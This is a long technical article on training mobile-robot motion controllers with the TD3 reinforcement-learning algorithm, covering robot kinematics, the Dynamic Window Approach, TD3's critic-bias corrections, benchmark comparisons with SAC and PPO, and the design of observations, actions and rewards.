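# Reinforcement-learning motion planning for mobile robots: the safety and failures of TD3 controllers

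## The navigation task and the place of a learned controller

A mobile robot crossing a room needs software that turns sensor readings and a destination into wheel speeds, a task called motion planning. Engineers long wrote the rules for this by hand. Many researchers now use reinforcement learning to train a small neural network for the task by trial and error in simulation. One widely used algorithm is Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in 2018. The trained network, called the controller or policy, takes in the robot's current observation and returns a velocity command.

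### The robot and how it moves

The usual test robot is a differential-drive base, which steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. It carries a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many rays. The Clearpath Jackal, for example, is the standard robot of the BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) Challenge, a yearly contest in driving through dense obstacle courses. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Jackal's LiDAR sweeps 270° in a single horizontal plane and that its top speed is 2 m/s.

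Three numbers fix the robot's pose: its position (x, y) and its heading θ. Two more make up the command: forward speed v and turning rate ω. Writing a prime for the rate of change, the motion obeys

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = ω.

The equations have no term for sideways motion. A robot too close to a wall on its left cannot slide to the right. It has to turn first, and its corners swing as it turns. If v and ω stay constant, the path is an arc of radius v/|ω|, so a robot driving at 0.5 m/s and turning at 1 rad/s traces a circle of radius 0.5 m.

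In this model, the robot can change its velocity instantly, but real motors take time to do so. *A Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance* (Ögren and Leonard, 2003) adds two equations, v′ = F/m and ω′ = τ/J, where F is the force on the robot, m its mass, τ the torque, and J its rotational inertia. Speed then changes gradually, and the robot needs some distance to stop. The extended model still leaves out wheel slip and computing delay.

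### Choosing a route and choosing a velocity

Navigation software normally splits the work between two programs. The global planner searches a map for a route to the goal. The local planner chooses velocities, several times a second, that follow the route and avoid obstacles the sensors detect. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes this division in Nav2, the main navigation package of the open-source Robot Operating System 2. Nav2's global planners work on a costmap, a grid that rates each cell on a scale from free to occupied, and they account for at most the robot's shape and turning radius. On a 10,000 m² map, their average planning times ranged from 39 to 94 milliseconds per route. The local planner handles acceleration limits and new obstacles.

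Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* also lists recovery behaviours for a stuck robot, including clearing false obstacles from the costmap, backing up, spinning in place and, if all else fails, sending an operator a message. A trained network run on a robot without this software has none of these fallbacks. Nav2's documentation also uses "controller" for any local planner, including hand-written ones, whereas in the learning literature it means the trained network.

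### The Dynamic Window Approach

The Dynamic Window Approach (DWA) is the classical local planner that researchers most often compare with learned ones. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996) introduced it in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* and ran it on a robot moving among people at up to 95 cm/s. DWA searches directly over velocity pairs (v, ω) in four steps.

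1. Find the dynamic window: the velocities the motors can reach within the next short interval.
2. Sample pairs from that window and project each one forward as an arc.
3. Discard every pair from which the robot could not stop before hitting something. On a straight line with braking rate a and free distance d, this means keeping v ≤ √(2ad).
4. Score the remaining arcs and execute the best pair, then start again.

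Jooyandeh, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026), in *D3DWA*, give a set of working numbers. Their planner runs ten times a second on a robot limited to 0.4 m/s, with accelerations of up to 2 m/s² and 3 rad/s². In one tenth of a second the speed can therefore change by 0.2 m/s and the turning rate by 0.3 rad/s. The planner samples 20 speeds and 40 turning rates, 800 candidates in all, and in its standard form projects each for 4 seconds. The score is

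J = w_p · progress + w_c · clearance + w_s · speed,

where progress is the reduction in distance to the goal, clearance is the smallest gap between the arc and any LiDAR point, and the planner first rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. (The 1990s version scored heading towards the goal in place of progress.)

Whether the robot reaches its goal then depends on the weights. Jooyandeh and colleagues tried three fixed settings in eight simulated environments. The robot reached two of the eight goals with the weight on speed doubled, five with the weight on clearance doubled, and six with the weight on progress doubled. It never collided, and every failure was a timeout at 60 seconds.

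That pattern has a theoretical explanation. Ögren and Leonard call DWA safe by construction because every command it accepts leaves the robot room to stop. But DWA doesn't force the robot to make progress, and they point out that one can build examples in which it circles forever or even moves steadily away from the goal. They add a function that measures the length of the shortest obstacle-free path to the goal, and require each command to reduce a combination of that length and the robot's kinetic energy. With this change, they can prove that the robot will reach the goal if the map is correct and nothing in it moves.

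The other common classical planner is the Timed Elastic Band, or TEB. It takes a stretch of the global route and uses a numerical optimiser to adjust the poses along it and the time between them, keeping the path short, quick and away from obstacles. Macenski and colleagues warn that TEB treats its constraints as soft. The optimiser weighs clearance against its other terms, so a poorly chosen weight can send the robot very close to an obstacle. DWA can pass just as close if its clearance weight is too low, but before scoring commands it discards any that would leave the robot no room to stop.

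### What a learned controller gains and gives up

A learned controller is attractive partly because it avoids this tuning. Cimurs, Suh and Lee (2021), in *Goal-Driven Autonomous Exploration Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the local planner with a TD3 network. The network takes 21 LiDAR distances and the direction and distance of the next waypoint, passes them through two hidden layers, and outputs v and ω. Training took 800 simulated runs, about eight hours on a desktop computer. Steering requires no costmap or projected arcs, so computing each command takes a few matrix multiplications. Training can also reward good results over a whole run, whereas DWA evaluates a few seconds of motion at a constant velocity.

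Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *TD3 Based Collision Free Motion Planning for Robot Navigation*, report a large improvement from a hybrid of TD3 and DWA. In a simulated space of 10 by 15 metres with fixed obstacles and pedestrians, the hybrid collided in 2 of 100 runs, plain DWA in 14 and TEB in 11. DWA's collisions are consistent with the safety argument above, because the stopping test treats moving pedestrians as stationary obstacles. But the paper does not give the weights for its DWA baseline. Jooyandeh and colleagues found that DWA's results varied between three settings, so a comparison with one unspecified setting is weak evidence about DWA in general.

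The learned controller omits the third step of the list, the explicit collision check. To find out why DWA turned left, an engineer can print the 800 arcs, see which ones the planner discarded, and find the LiDAR point responsible. The network has no list of arcs to inspect. It may well have learned to turn away from near surfaces, but no quantity inside it is labelled as the distance to a collision, and no line of code blocks a command that would cause one.

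Several designs keep the check and use learning elsewhere. D3DWA trains a network to pick the weights and the projection time at each step, while DWA still generates and tests the arcs; it reached all eight goals. *Learning-Based Navigation for Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) lets a network choose only among DWA's feasible candidates. The winners of the 2024 BARN Challenge trained a network to imitate a classical planner and output velocity commands directly. Xiao and colleagues record it as the first win for end-to-end learning in the physical contest. For the physical courses, the team added a separate geometric layer that tested each command against the LiDAR data. The robot completed all ten runs on the first two courses and failed all five on the third.

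### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning describes the task as a loop. At each step the robot is in a state s, the controller picks an action a, the state changes, and the training program assigns a numerical reward r. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a typical version for LiDAR robots. The state consists of the scan, the distance and bearing of the goal, and the current v and ω. The action is the next commanded v and ω. The reward is a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision, and a small reward at every other step to encourage movement towards the goal. An episode is one run from start to finish. In the training of Cimurs and colleagues, an episode ended at the goal, at a collision, or after 500 steps.

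The controller, or policy, written π, should collect as much reward as possible over the episode. Later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards and penalties count in training. With γ = 0.99, a collision penalty 100 steps away, which is ten seconds of driving at ten commands a second, keeps about 37% of its weight. With γ = 0.9, it keeps less than 0.003%, so the controller has practically no reason to avoid a trap ten seconds ahead.

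A value function gives the average G to expect from a given state under a given policy. The version TD3 uses, Q(s, a), gives the average when the robot first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. It satisfies a consistency condition,

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ],

with s′ the next state, and this is what makes it learnable from single steps of experience. TD3 trains networks called critics to estimate Q and a network called the actor to choose actions that score well on those estimates. After training only the actor goes onto the robot.

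Judging a policy by its average score allows it to trade a higher risk of collision for a faster route. Suppose the robot gains 100 points for arriving and loses 100 for a collision. If taking a narrow gap raises the chance of crashing by one percentage point, the added risk lowers the average score by 2 points. If the gap also saves 3 points' worth of time, the policy with the best average score takes it. DWA's stopping test does not allow time savings to offset collision risk.

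### What the observation leaves out

The theory behind these definitions assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but a LiDAR scan leaves much of that out. It does not show anything behind the first surface each ray hits, beyond the sensor's range, or outside its field of view, which for Cimurs and colleagues was the half-circle in front of the robot. It covers only one horizontal slice of the room, so a scanner at ankle height detects a table's legs but misses its top. Their robot carried two scanners at different heights and kept the shorter distance. A single scan also shows where a pedestrian is but not which way they are walking.

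Mapless navigation, which means driving to a goal using only current sensor readings and the goal's relative position, is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process. The controller receives an observation that depends on the true state, but not the state itself. Papers in this field often write "state" when they mean this observation. A network without memory must issue the same command for the same inputs, whether the corridor ahead leads out of the building or into a closed alcove that the robot left a minute ago. A critic that receives the same inputs can at best learn an average over the situations that produce them, some harmless and some not.

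Cimurs and colleagues ran their TD3 controller in a real building, both with a global layer that supplied waypoints and without one. Both versions reached the goal in all five runs. On average, the robot drove 41 metres in 88 seconds with waypoints, compared with 77 metres in 172 seconds without them.

### Three separate demands

People who call a controller safe or reliable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

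The first requirement is that the robot never collides, meaning that its outline never shares a point with any obstacle. One recorded crash shows that a controller fails this requirement. The second is that the robot eventually comes within a set distance of the goal. A parked robot meets the first requirement but not the second. No finite recording can prove that a robot will never arrive, so experimenters impose a time limit and count timeouts. The third requirement is that the controller behaves the same under small disturbances. If every input changes by at most a small amount ε, the command must change by at most a stated amount δ. This requirement applies only to the network, not to the robot's position relative to obstacles, so a network that commands full speed ahead whatever the scan shows meets it perfectly.

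The gap between the first two is clear in *CeDR-Nav* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran five local planners on the 300 public BARN maps.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 53.00% | 6.00% | 41.00% |
| Elastic Band (TEB's forerunner) | 55.00% | 12.67% | 32.33% |
| BARN's end-to-end learned baseline | 50.67% | 49.00% | 0.33% |
| DRL-DCLP (reinforcement learning) | 84.00% | 6.67% | 9.33% |
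| CeDR-Nav (imitation learning) | 86.33% | 3.00% | 10.67% |

DWA and the end-to-end baseline succeed about equally often, but when they fail, DWA stops and waits while the end-to-end baseline drives into obstacles. Success rates alone would hide this difference. The ranking by success rate is also unstable, since the 2024 BARN results put the end-to-end baseline above DWA. DRL-DCLP collides about as often as DWA and reaches the goal far more often, so a learned controller doesn't have to trade one fault for the other.

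The third demand needs careful wording. If a pillar stands directly ahead with equal room on both sides, a good controller can pass on either side, so somewhere near the midline a change of a few millimetres flips the command from left to right, unless the robot slows down first. A sensible specification exempts such places or requires only the outcome, not the command, to stay the same. Developers usually try to meet the demand by adding noise during training. Cimurs and colleagues added random errors to the sensor readings and the actions, which exposes the network to disturbances but does not limit how it responds to disturbances absent from training.

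### Small LiDAR controllers in 2026

Much larger models now do a related task with cameras. *NavWAM* (Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model with 2 billion parameters to steer a robot to the place shown in a photograph, and compares it with OmniVLA, a navigation model with 7 billion. A controller whose only inputs are distances and a bearing cannot use a picture as a goal. Small networks still do well at squeezing between obstacles. CeDR-Nav's controller has two hidden layers of 256 units and trains in about 12 seconds on one graphics card, once the demonstrations exist. In physical tests on three robots it completed all 80 trials, including ten in which a pedestrian stepped into the way. It learned by imitation rather than with TD3, but it does the same task as a TD3 controller, turning range readings and a goal into two velocities. The two kinds of model have not been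 compared on a common test. NavWAM's physical trials took place in offices, a storage room and hallways and ended within a metre of the goal, while the physical BARN courses leave a few centimetres around the robot. Navigating such tight spaces is still an unsolved problem. According to the contest's page, *ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge* (2026), autonomous robots continue to collide or get stuck.

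## How TD3 trains a controller

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which makes three changes to an older algorithm, DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient). DDPG has the same kind of actor but only one critic. All three changes deal with errors in the critic's estimates, and none deals specifically with collisions.

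### One step of training

TD3 uses six networks: the actor π, the critics Q₁ and Q₂, and a slowly updated copy of each, called a target network and marked with a prime. Training repeats the following cycle, shown here with the 2018 settings.

1. The actor computes a command a from the observation s, and the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 so that the robot also tries nearby commands. (For the first 1,000 or 10,000 steps, depending on the task, the commands are entirely random.)
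2. The record (s, a, r, s′) goes into the replay buffer, which holds all the experience so far.
3. The program draws 100 records at random from the buffer. Most of them date from earlier versions of the actor. TD3 can learn from them anyway, which makes it an off-policy algorithm.
4. For each record, the program computes a target y, a fresh estimate of what the command was worth.
5. Both critics shift to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a))².
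6. On every second step, the actor shifts too, and each target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the network it copies. This fraction is τ = 0.005.

The target in step 4 is

y = r + γ min( Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã) ), with ã = π′(s′) + ε.

ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped at ±0.5. Suppose the reward r is 0.3, γ is 0.99, and the two target critics give estimates of 42 and 35 for the next step. TD3 uses the lower estimate, so the target is 0.3 + 0.99 × 35 = 34.95. The first critic alone would have given a target of 41.88. If Q₁'s estimate for the stored command is 40, training toward 34.95 lowers it, whereas training toward 41.88 would have raised it.

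When an event such as a collision ends the episode, there is no next step, so the record's target is just r. Fujimoto and colleagues keep the second term when the episode times out, because the robot could have driven on.

The actor's update follows the deterministic policy gradient:

∇φ J = average of [ ∇a Q₁(s, a) at a = π(s) ] × ∇φ π(s),

where φ stands for the actor's weights and J for the expected total reward. The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate: how much it would rise if the robot drove a little faster or turned a little harder. The second converts that into a change of weights. If Q₁ rises with a slightly sharper left turn, the actor will turn left slightly more sharply the next time it gets that observation. The recorded rewards don't appear in this formula. Whatever the actor learns about collisions reaches it through the slope of Q₁, so an error in that slope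 becomes an error in the driving.

### Why DDPG overestimates

Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high. Suppose turning left and turning right are each worth 50 points, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 48 or 52, independently of the other. At least one estimate is 52 in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate is 51 on average, although neither turn is worth more than 50.

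An actor doesn't compare a list of commands. It moves up a slope, and Fujimoto and colleagues had to show that the same thing happens there. They compare two ways of updating the same actor by a small step. The critic-led update follows the slope of the critic's estimate. The ideal update follows the slope of the true value, which is unknown in practice. For a small enough step, each does at least as well as the other by its own measure. If the critic doesn't underrate the ideal actor on average, the inequalities line up:

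estimate (critic-led) ≥ estimate (ideal) ≥ truth (ideal) ≥ truth (critic-led).

So the critic's estimate for the actor it has just shaped is, on average, at least as high as the truth, and usually higher.

Even tiny errors can accumulate, because each target contains the estimate for the next step, which contains the one after that. With γ = 0.99, a steady error of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. The actor then moves towards the overrated commands, and the critic learns from targets that include them. On two simulated walking tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues compared DDPG's average estimate over 10,000 states with the actual rewards from 1,000 episodes and found that the estimates were clearly too high.

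Driving during training corrects some of these errors. If the critic overrates a narrow gap, the robot tries it and crashes, and the crash goes into the buffer. This only works for situations the simulator produces often enough, and it stops when training stops.

### What each change repairs

Taking the lower of two estimates limits the overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues first tried using the target network for the second estimate, as a well-known algorithm for discrete actions does, but the actor changed so slowly that the two networks gave nearly the same answer. Two separately trained critics worked better. However, they learn from the same buffer, so their errors are not independent, and the second estimate is sometimes even higher than the first. TD3 therefore uses the lower of the two rather than always using the second.

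TD3 updates the actor half as often as the critics. This delay gives the critics time to correct errors in their value estimates before the actor learns from them. In one experiment, the estimates converged at every target-network speed when the actor was fixed, but fast-moving target networks made them diverge once the actor was also learning.

A critic can accidentally give one exact command a high value and the commands on either side low ones, and a deterministic actor will learn to output that command. Target smoothing reduces this problem by adding the noise ε to the command used in the target, which spreads the value over nearby commands.

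Fujimoto and colleagues then removed the changes one at a time. The scores below are average rewards over ten training runs on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant.

| Version | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 3,305 | 4,185 |
| Without delayed updates | 2,407 | 3,754 |
| Without target smoothing | 2,393 | 4,155 |
| Without the minimum of two critics | 1,837 | 850 |
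| DDPG with TD3's network and settings | 1,062 | 564 |
| The same DDPG plus the minimum only | 1,134 | 3,819 |

On Ant, the minimum accounts for nearly the whole gain. On Hopper, the minimum alone adds almost nothing, and the score passes 3,000 only with all three changes. Ant scores varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation of the best scores was 1,000), so the losses from dropping the delay or the smoothing could be due to chance. On a third task, HalfCheetah, TD3 scored slightly higher without the minimum, at 9,793 against 9,533. The results are good evidence that the changes improve learning, but the tasks reward moving forward and have no obstacles, so they don't measure how a LiDAR robot behaves near a wall.

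### The opposite error

The lower of two noisy numbers is too low on average. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lower one averages −σ/√π, or about −0.56σ. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, use the general formula

average error = (m₁ + m₂)/2 − √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / √(2π),

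where m₁ and m₂ are the critics' own average errors and ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.9 and equal spreads, the second term shrinks to 0.18σ. If both critics start out too high by the same amount m and their errors are independent, the result is too low only when σ is more than about 1.8m. TD3's estimates can therefore err in either direction.

Saglam and colleagues tracked TD3's value estimates on six simulated control tasks and found that they started too high but mostly ended up too low. On the Ant task, the gap between the estimated and true values kept growing. The researchers attribute the underestimation to rewards that vary widely. Navigation rewards also vary widely, so the same problem would probably occur there, but the study didn't include any navigation tasks.

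Underestimation causes trouble when the critic undervalues some commands more than others. If it undervalued every command by 5 points, its slope would be unchanged and so would the actor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers underestimation usually less dangerous than overestimation, because underestimation may slow learning, whereas overestimation drives the actor towards rewards that don't exist. Saglam and colleagues agree but point out that an undervalued good action can go unused for a long time. A mobile robot, for example, might take a needless detour around a doorway it has rarely driven through.

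Their remedy adds a third critic and uses the target min(max(Q₁′, Q₂′), Q₃′). If the critics' errors are independent, this halves the bias to about −0.28σ. The new algorithm matched or beat TD3 on twelve tasks. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) lists three more algorithms, DARC, SD3 and GD3, that address the same problem.

A simpler idea is to drop the minimum. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaced it with the average or the maximum in SAC, a close relative of TD3, and small actors performed better. This is relevant to navigation, where actors are small. In *ADDQ* (2025), however, the versions without the minimum performed much worse than the version with it.

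Two papers on humanoid robots suggest that the disagreement comes from whether the critics use layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside each layer to a standard range. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) found that the minimum generally helped in critics without it. The follow-up, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), found that the average worked better in critics with it. A developer who changes the critic's design should compare the minimum and the average again.

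### Does smoothing make a controller safer?

The 2018 paper uses the word "safer" twice, once about taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates and once about target policy smoothing, but it reports no experiment on safety.

Smoothing is said to give higher value to actions that still work when slightly disturbed, and in a simple case it does. Suppose a tight turn past a post is worth 50 points when the robot executes it exactly, but one in ten noisy versions clips the post and is worth −100. The smoothed value of the tight turn is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, which is lower than that of a wider turn worth 45 with or without noise. But if the wider turn is slow and worth only 30, the tight turn has the higher value despite the risk of hitting the post.

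The disturbance is also small, and it affects only the commands. The actor's output runs from −1 to 1. If that range maps to speeds from 0 to 0.5 m/s, noise of 0.2 is 0.05 m/s, which moves the robot 5 mm in a tenth of a second. Fresh noise enters every target, so the critics in effect estimate returns for a controller that jitters all the time, but most of the jitter cancels out. The scan in s′ stays as recorded. If a glass door returns no reading, the target actor works from the wrong distances, and adding noise to its command does not prepare the controller for that sensing error.

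Fujimoto and colleagues reason that taking the minimum of the two critics' values favours states where the estimates vary little. That variation reflects error in the estimates, which is different from risk. If a robot crashes in one of every ten runs through a corridor, but the corridor has appeared thousands of times in training, both critics will give it nearly the same value, and taking the minimum will barely lower the estimate.

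With or without these changes, TD3's objective does not forbid collisions, though constrained versions add an explicit limit on risk. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm trained with a penalty that applied only on contact. The arm had to reach past two pillars that it could not sense, whose radius was 30 mm during training. The trained arm passed within 9.6 mm of them. When the radius was increased to 55 mm, the arm reached the goal without a collision in fewer than 10% of episodes. An extra penalty for coming close widened the gap to 47.9 mm and kept success above 88%.

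The main runs used PPO, another training algorithm, but Hao found the same pattern with SAC and TD3, and also when the arm could sense the pillars. So TD3's smoothing did not produce the missing margin. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a margin in only one or two of ten runs. Such a penalty is zero at every distance outside the pillar, so it has no slope to push the arm away.

### A longer delay in navigation

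The delay is one of the few parts of TD3 that researchers have varied on LiDAR robots. In *Improving Generalization in Aerial and Terrestrial Mobile Robots Control*, Grando, Steinmetz and colleagues (2024) trained controllers that updated the actor every 2, 4 or 8 steps. They tested each one in its simulated training room and in a room with a different arrangement of obstacles.

| Actor update every | Ground robot, known room | Ground robot, new room | Drone, known room | Drone, new room |
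|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 94% | 71% | 83% | 16% |
| 4 steps | 97% | 72% | 100% | 74% |
| 8 steps | 99% | 85% | 100% | 99% |

The figures are success rates, and a longer delay looks much better in the new rooms. But Grando and colleagues trained only one controller per setting, and two TD3 runs with identical settings can turn out very differently, as the spread on Ant shows. Their program also applies the delay to the target networks, which therefore update a quarter as often at an interval of 8 as at an interval of 2, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of updating the actor less often. Fujimoto and colleagues also expected some benefit from a longer delay, but kept to 2 because too few actor updates would cripple learning. The results justify trying 4 and 8 with several training runs each, but don't yet justify expecting 99% success in an unfamiliar room.

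### Successors

Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, made four additions to TD3 and called the result TD7. The first is a pair of networks that learns to predict the next state and gives the actor and critics extra inputs based on what it has learned. The second is a replay buffer that more often samples records the critics got badly wrong. The third, used only when training on a fixed dataset, is imitation of recorded actions. The fourth is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the best actor so far. After 5 million steps, TD7 scored 10,133 on Ant, compared with 5,589 for TD3. The gap was smaller on Hopper, where TD7 scored 4,075 and TD3 scored 3,682. The extra inputs at first made the value estimates jump, so TD7 also keeps the next-step value in each target within the range of values already seen in the data.

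The checkpoint is the addition most obviously useful in navigation. TD3's actor changes throughout training, and the last version may be worse than one from an hour earlier. TD7 holds the actor fixed for several episodes and saves it only if its worst episode is better than the saved copy's worst. This filters out erratic controllers but doesn't guarantee that the saved one is good, because a controller that collides in 5% of episodes still gets through 20 of them without a collision 36% of the time.

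FastTD3 is a version of TD3 designed to train quickly. It runs many simulated robots in parallel, draws 32,768 records per update instead of 100, and has its critics predict a distribution of total reward instead of one number. Seo and colleagues used it to solve a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on one graphics card. TD3 is still used in this form. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) chose FastTD3 as its standard algorithm.

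### TD3 against SAC and PPO

The main alternatives are Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). SAC also has a replay buffer and takes the minimum of two critics, but its actor outputs a probability distribution over commands, and the target includes a bonus for keeping that distribution broad:

y = r + γ [ min(Q₁′, Q₂′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ].

The factor α sets the size of the bonus. TD3 needs separate noise to explore, whereas SAC learns how much to vary its commands. PPO is on-policy. It collects a batch of driving data with the current actor, uses the batch to make a limited change to the actor, and then discards the batch.

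In the 2018 paper, TD3 beat PPO and SAC by a wide margin, scoring 4,372 on Ant against 1,083 for PPO and 655 for SAC. According to the paper's supplement, this was an early version of SAC that did not take the minimum of two critics' estimates, and it was trained with one update per step where SAC's developers used four. The supplement adds that the newer version was competitive with TD3. More recent results put SAC slightly ahead. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports overall scores of 0.904 for SAC and 0.796 for TD3 on standard control tasks. TD3 and SAC can learn faster than PPO because they reuse old data. In the sprinting study, they finished training in about 12 hours, while PPO took 36 to 48. The PPO runner was also slower, covering about 60 m in ten seconds while the others covered 100 m.

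In navigation tests, PPO more often performs best. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), a robot trained with PPO to move among people succeeded in about 95% of runs and caused almost no collisions. The success rate was 88% with SAC and 82% with TQC, a variant of SAC, and the TQC-trained robot caused collisions in about 15% of runs. *Bench-Push* (2025) also found PPO generally better than SAC, in a maze of movable obstacles. Neither study included TD3. *Autonomous Navigation of 4WIS4WID Agricultural Field Mobile Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared TD3 with three other algorithms in simulated crop rows. PPO came first and TD3 tied for last.

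PPO is not necessarily the better choice for every robot, because a comparison under one reward partly measures which algorithm the reward suits. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid with a reward that others had tuned for PPO, and FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements. With stronger penalties, FastTD3 produced a smooth gait, but PPO produced one that was too slow. Other differences can matter as much. *CTSAC* (2025) reports that TD3 did best in one of its simulated worlds and generalised poorly to the rest, but it compared TD3 at default settings with a version of SAC that had a larger kind of network and a graded series of training worlds.

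Ali (2024), in *Robot Exploration and Navigation in Unseen Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer to a direct test. Ali trained a simulated Jackal on laser scans with TD3 and with SAC, then ran each controller 1,000 times in a world not used in training. TD3 succeeded in 52% of runs and SAC in 46%, and every failed run ended in a collision. The six-point lead is weak evidence that TD3 is better, because the paper doesn't report repeated training runs and some of its numbers conflict. For example, it lists a peak training success of 6% for TD3 but a final average of 67%.

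## Designing the observations, actions and reward

TD3 specifies how the actor and critics learn, but the developer still has to choose the network's inputs, what its outputs mean, and which events to reward or penalize. The controller that Cimurs and colleagues trained is a useful example because its design is simple. It takes in 23 numbers and returns two, and its reward has three cases. Several of its limits follow directly from these choices, so longer training would not remove them.

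### What the network receives

The scanners cover the half-circle in front of the robot out to 10 metres. The software divides their rays into 21 groups of neighbours, each about 8.6° wide, and passes only the shortest distance in each group to the network. The other two inputs, the distance and direction of the next waypoint, are relative to the robot, so identical corridors produce the same inputs anywhere in a building. *Robust Path Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a TD3 controller that also receives the goal's fixed map coordinates, so its network could learn behaviour that works only in the training room.

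Keeping only the shortest distance in each group of rays is a cautious way to detect obstacles, since a single ray that hits a chair leg shortens the reading for the whole group. But it can also hide gaps, because a group reads as open only if all its rays pass through. At 3 metres, a group is 45 cm wide, so a gap must be about 90 cm wide before it is certain to contain one whole group. A narrower doorway may look like solid wall until the robot gets closer. At 1 metre, a 30 cm gap is enough.

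The alternative is to keep a few single rays and discard the rest. Van Rietbergen (2022), in *Toward Reliable Robot Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with DDPG on a simulated robot, spacing the rays evenly around the full circle. The success rate rose from 44% with 10 rays to 54% with 20 and 94% with 40. More rays did not improve it further, with 91% at both 120 and 360 rays and 87% at 720. With too few rays, the robot clipped the ends of walls, and moving obstacles slipped between the rays. Even 40 rays are 47 cm apart at 3 metres, so they can miss a table leg. Merging rays is safer because the error it can cause, hiding a gap, usually only delays the robot.

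A network can also take the whole scan. Ali, Dogru and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robot Navigation Using Randomized Goal Selection*, used all 720 readings. *iTD3-CLN* added a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns along the scan, and reported 30–50% better generalisation in unfamiliar scenes. It also changed the critics' targets and the sampling from the replay buffer, so the convolutional network may account for only part of the improvement.

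The network's 23 inputs contain no information about what is behind the robot, so the network cannot detect a person walking up from behind or a box that the robot's rear corner will hit as it turns. The inputs also omit the robot's speed, so the network gives the same command whether the robot is standing still or moving at full speed, although the robot's stopping distance differs.

The network also has no memory, and the simplest remedy is to give it several recent scans at once. Van Rietbergen tested this with TD3 among moving obstacles. The success rate was 94% with one scan, 96% with three or five, and 95% with ten. Differences this small could easily be chance. At ten scans a second, even ten scans cover only one second, which may show how a pedestrian is moving but not where the robot has already been.

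### What the outputs can command

The network's last layer applies tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The program then scales the two outputs, a₁ and a₂, into velocities:

v = 0.5 × (a₁ + 1)/2 m/s,  ω = 1 × a₂ rad/s.

An output of a₁ = 0 drives the robot forward at 0.25 m/s, and the robot stops only as a₁ approaches −1. It cannot reverse at any output. Cimurs and colleagues left reverse out because the scanners could not detect obstacles behind the robot. A robot that has driven into a narrow dead end must therefore turn on the spot to get out, and it is stuck if its corners have no room to swing.

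Tanh also makes stopping hard to learn or unlearn. The actor's update includes the slope of tanh, 1 − a₁². At a₁ = −0.98, when the robot is moving at 5 mm/s, the slope is 0.04, so the same signal from the critic changes the output about 25 times more slowly than at half speed.

Van Rietbergen let a TD3 robot drive backward and gave it a 360-degree scan. In 100 trials, successes rose from 97 to 99 and collisions fell from two to none, differences too small to rule out chance. The robot learned something like a three-point turn, and its average path grew from 4.8 to 5.6 metres because it backed away from obstacles. Van Rietbergen also had to adjust the random exploration, because the robot jittered around its starting point when forward and backward commands were equally likely.

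The controller in *Robust Path Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* has fewer options because its network chooses only the turning rate, up to π/4 rad/s. A formula sets the speed, from 1 m/s on a straight line to 0.5 m/s in the sharpest turn, so the robot cannot stop. Its tightest circle has a radius of 0.64 metres. If a wide wall appears squarely ahead at less than that distance, the robot will hit it, whatever the network has learned.

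### What the reward pays for

Cimurs and colleagues give the robot a reward r_g when it comes close enough to the waypoint and a penalty r_c when it collides. Every other step earns

v − |ω|.

Driving straight at full speed earns 0.5 per step, standing still earns 0, and spinning on the spot loses up to 1. This per-step reward favours smooth, fast driving but doesn't depend on the waypoint. A robot circling the 10 by 10 metre training arena at full speed on a 4-metre radius would collect 0.375 per step, or a discounted total of about 37 at γ = 0.99. If reaching the waypoint were worth less than that, the best policy would be to keep circling.

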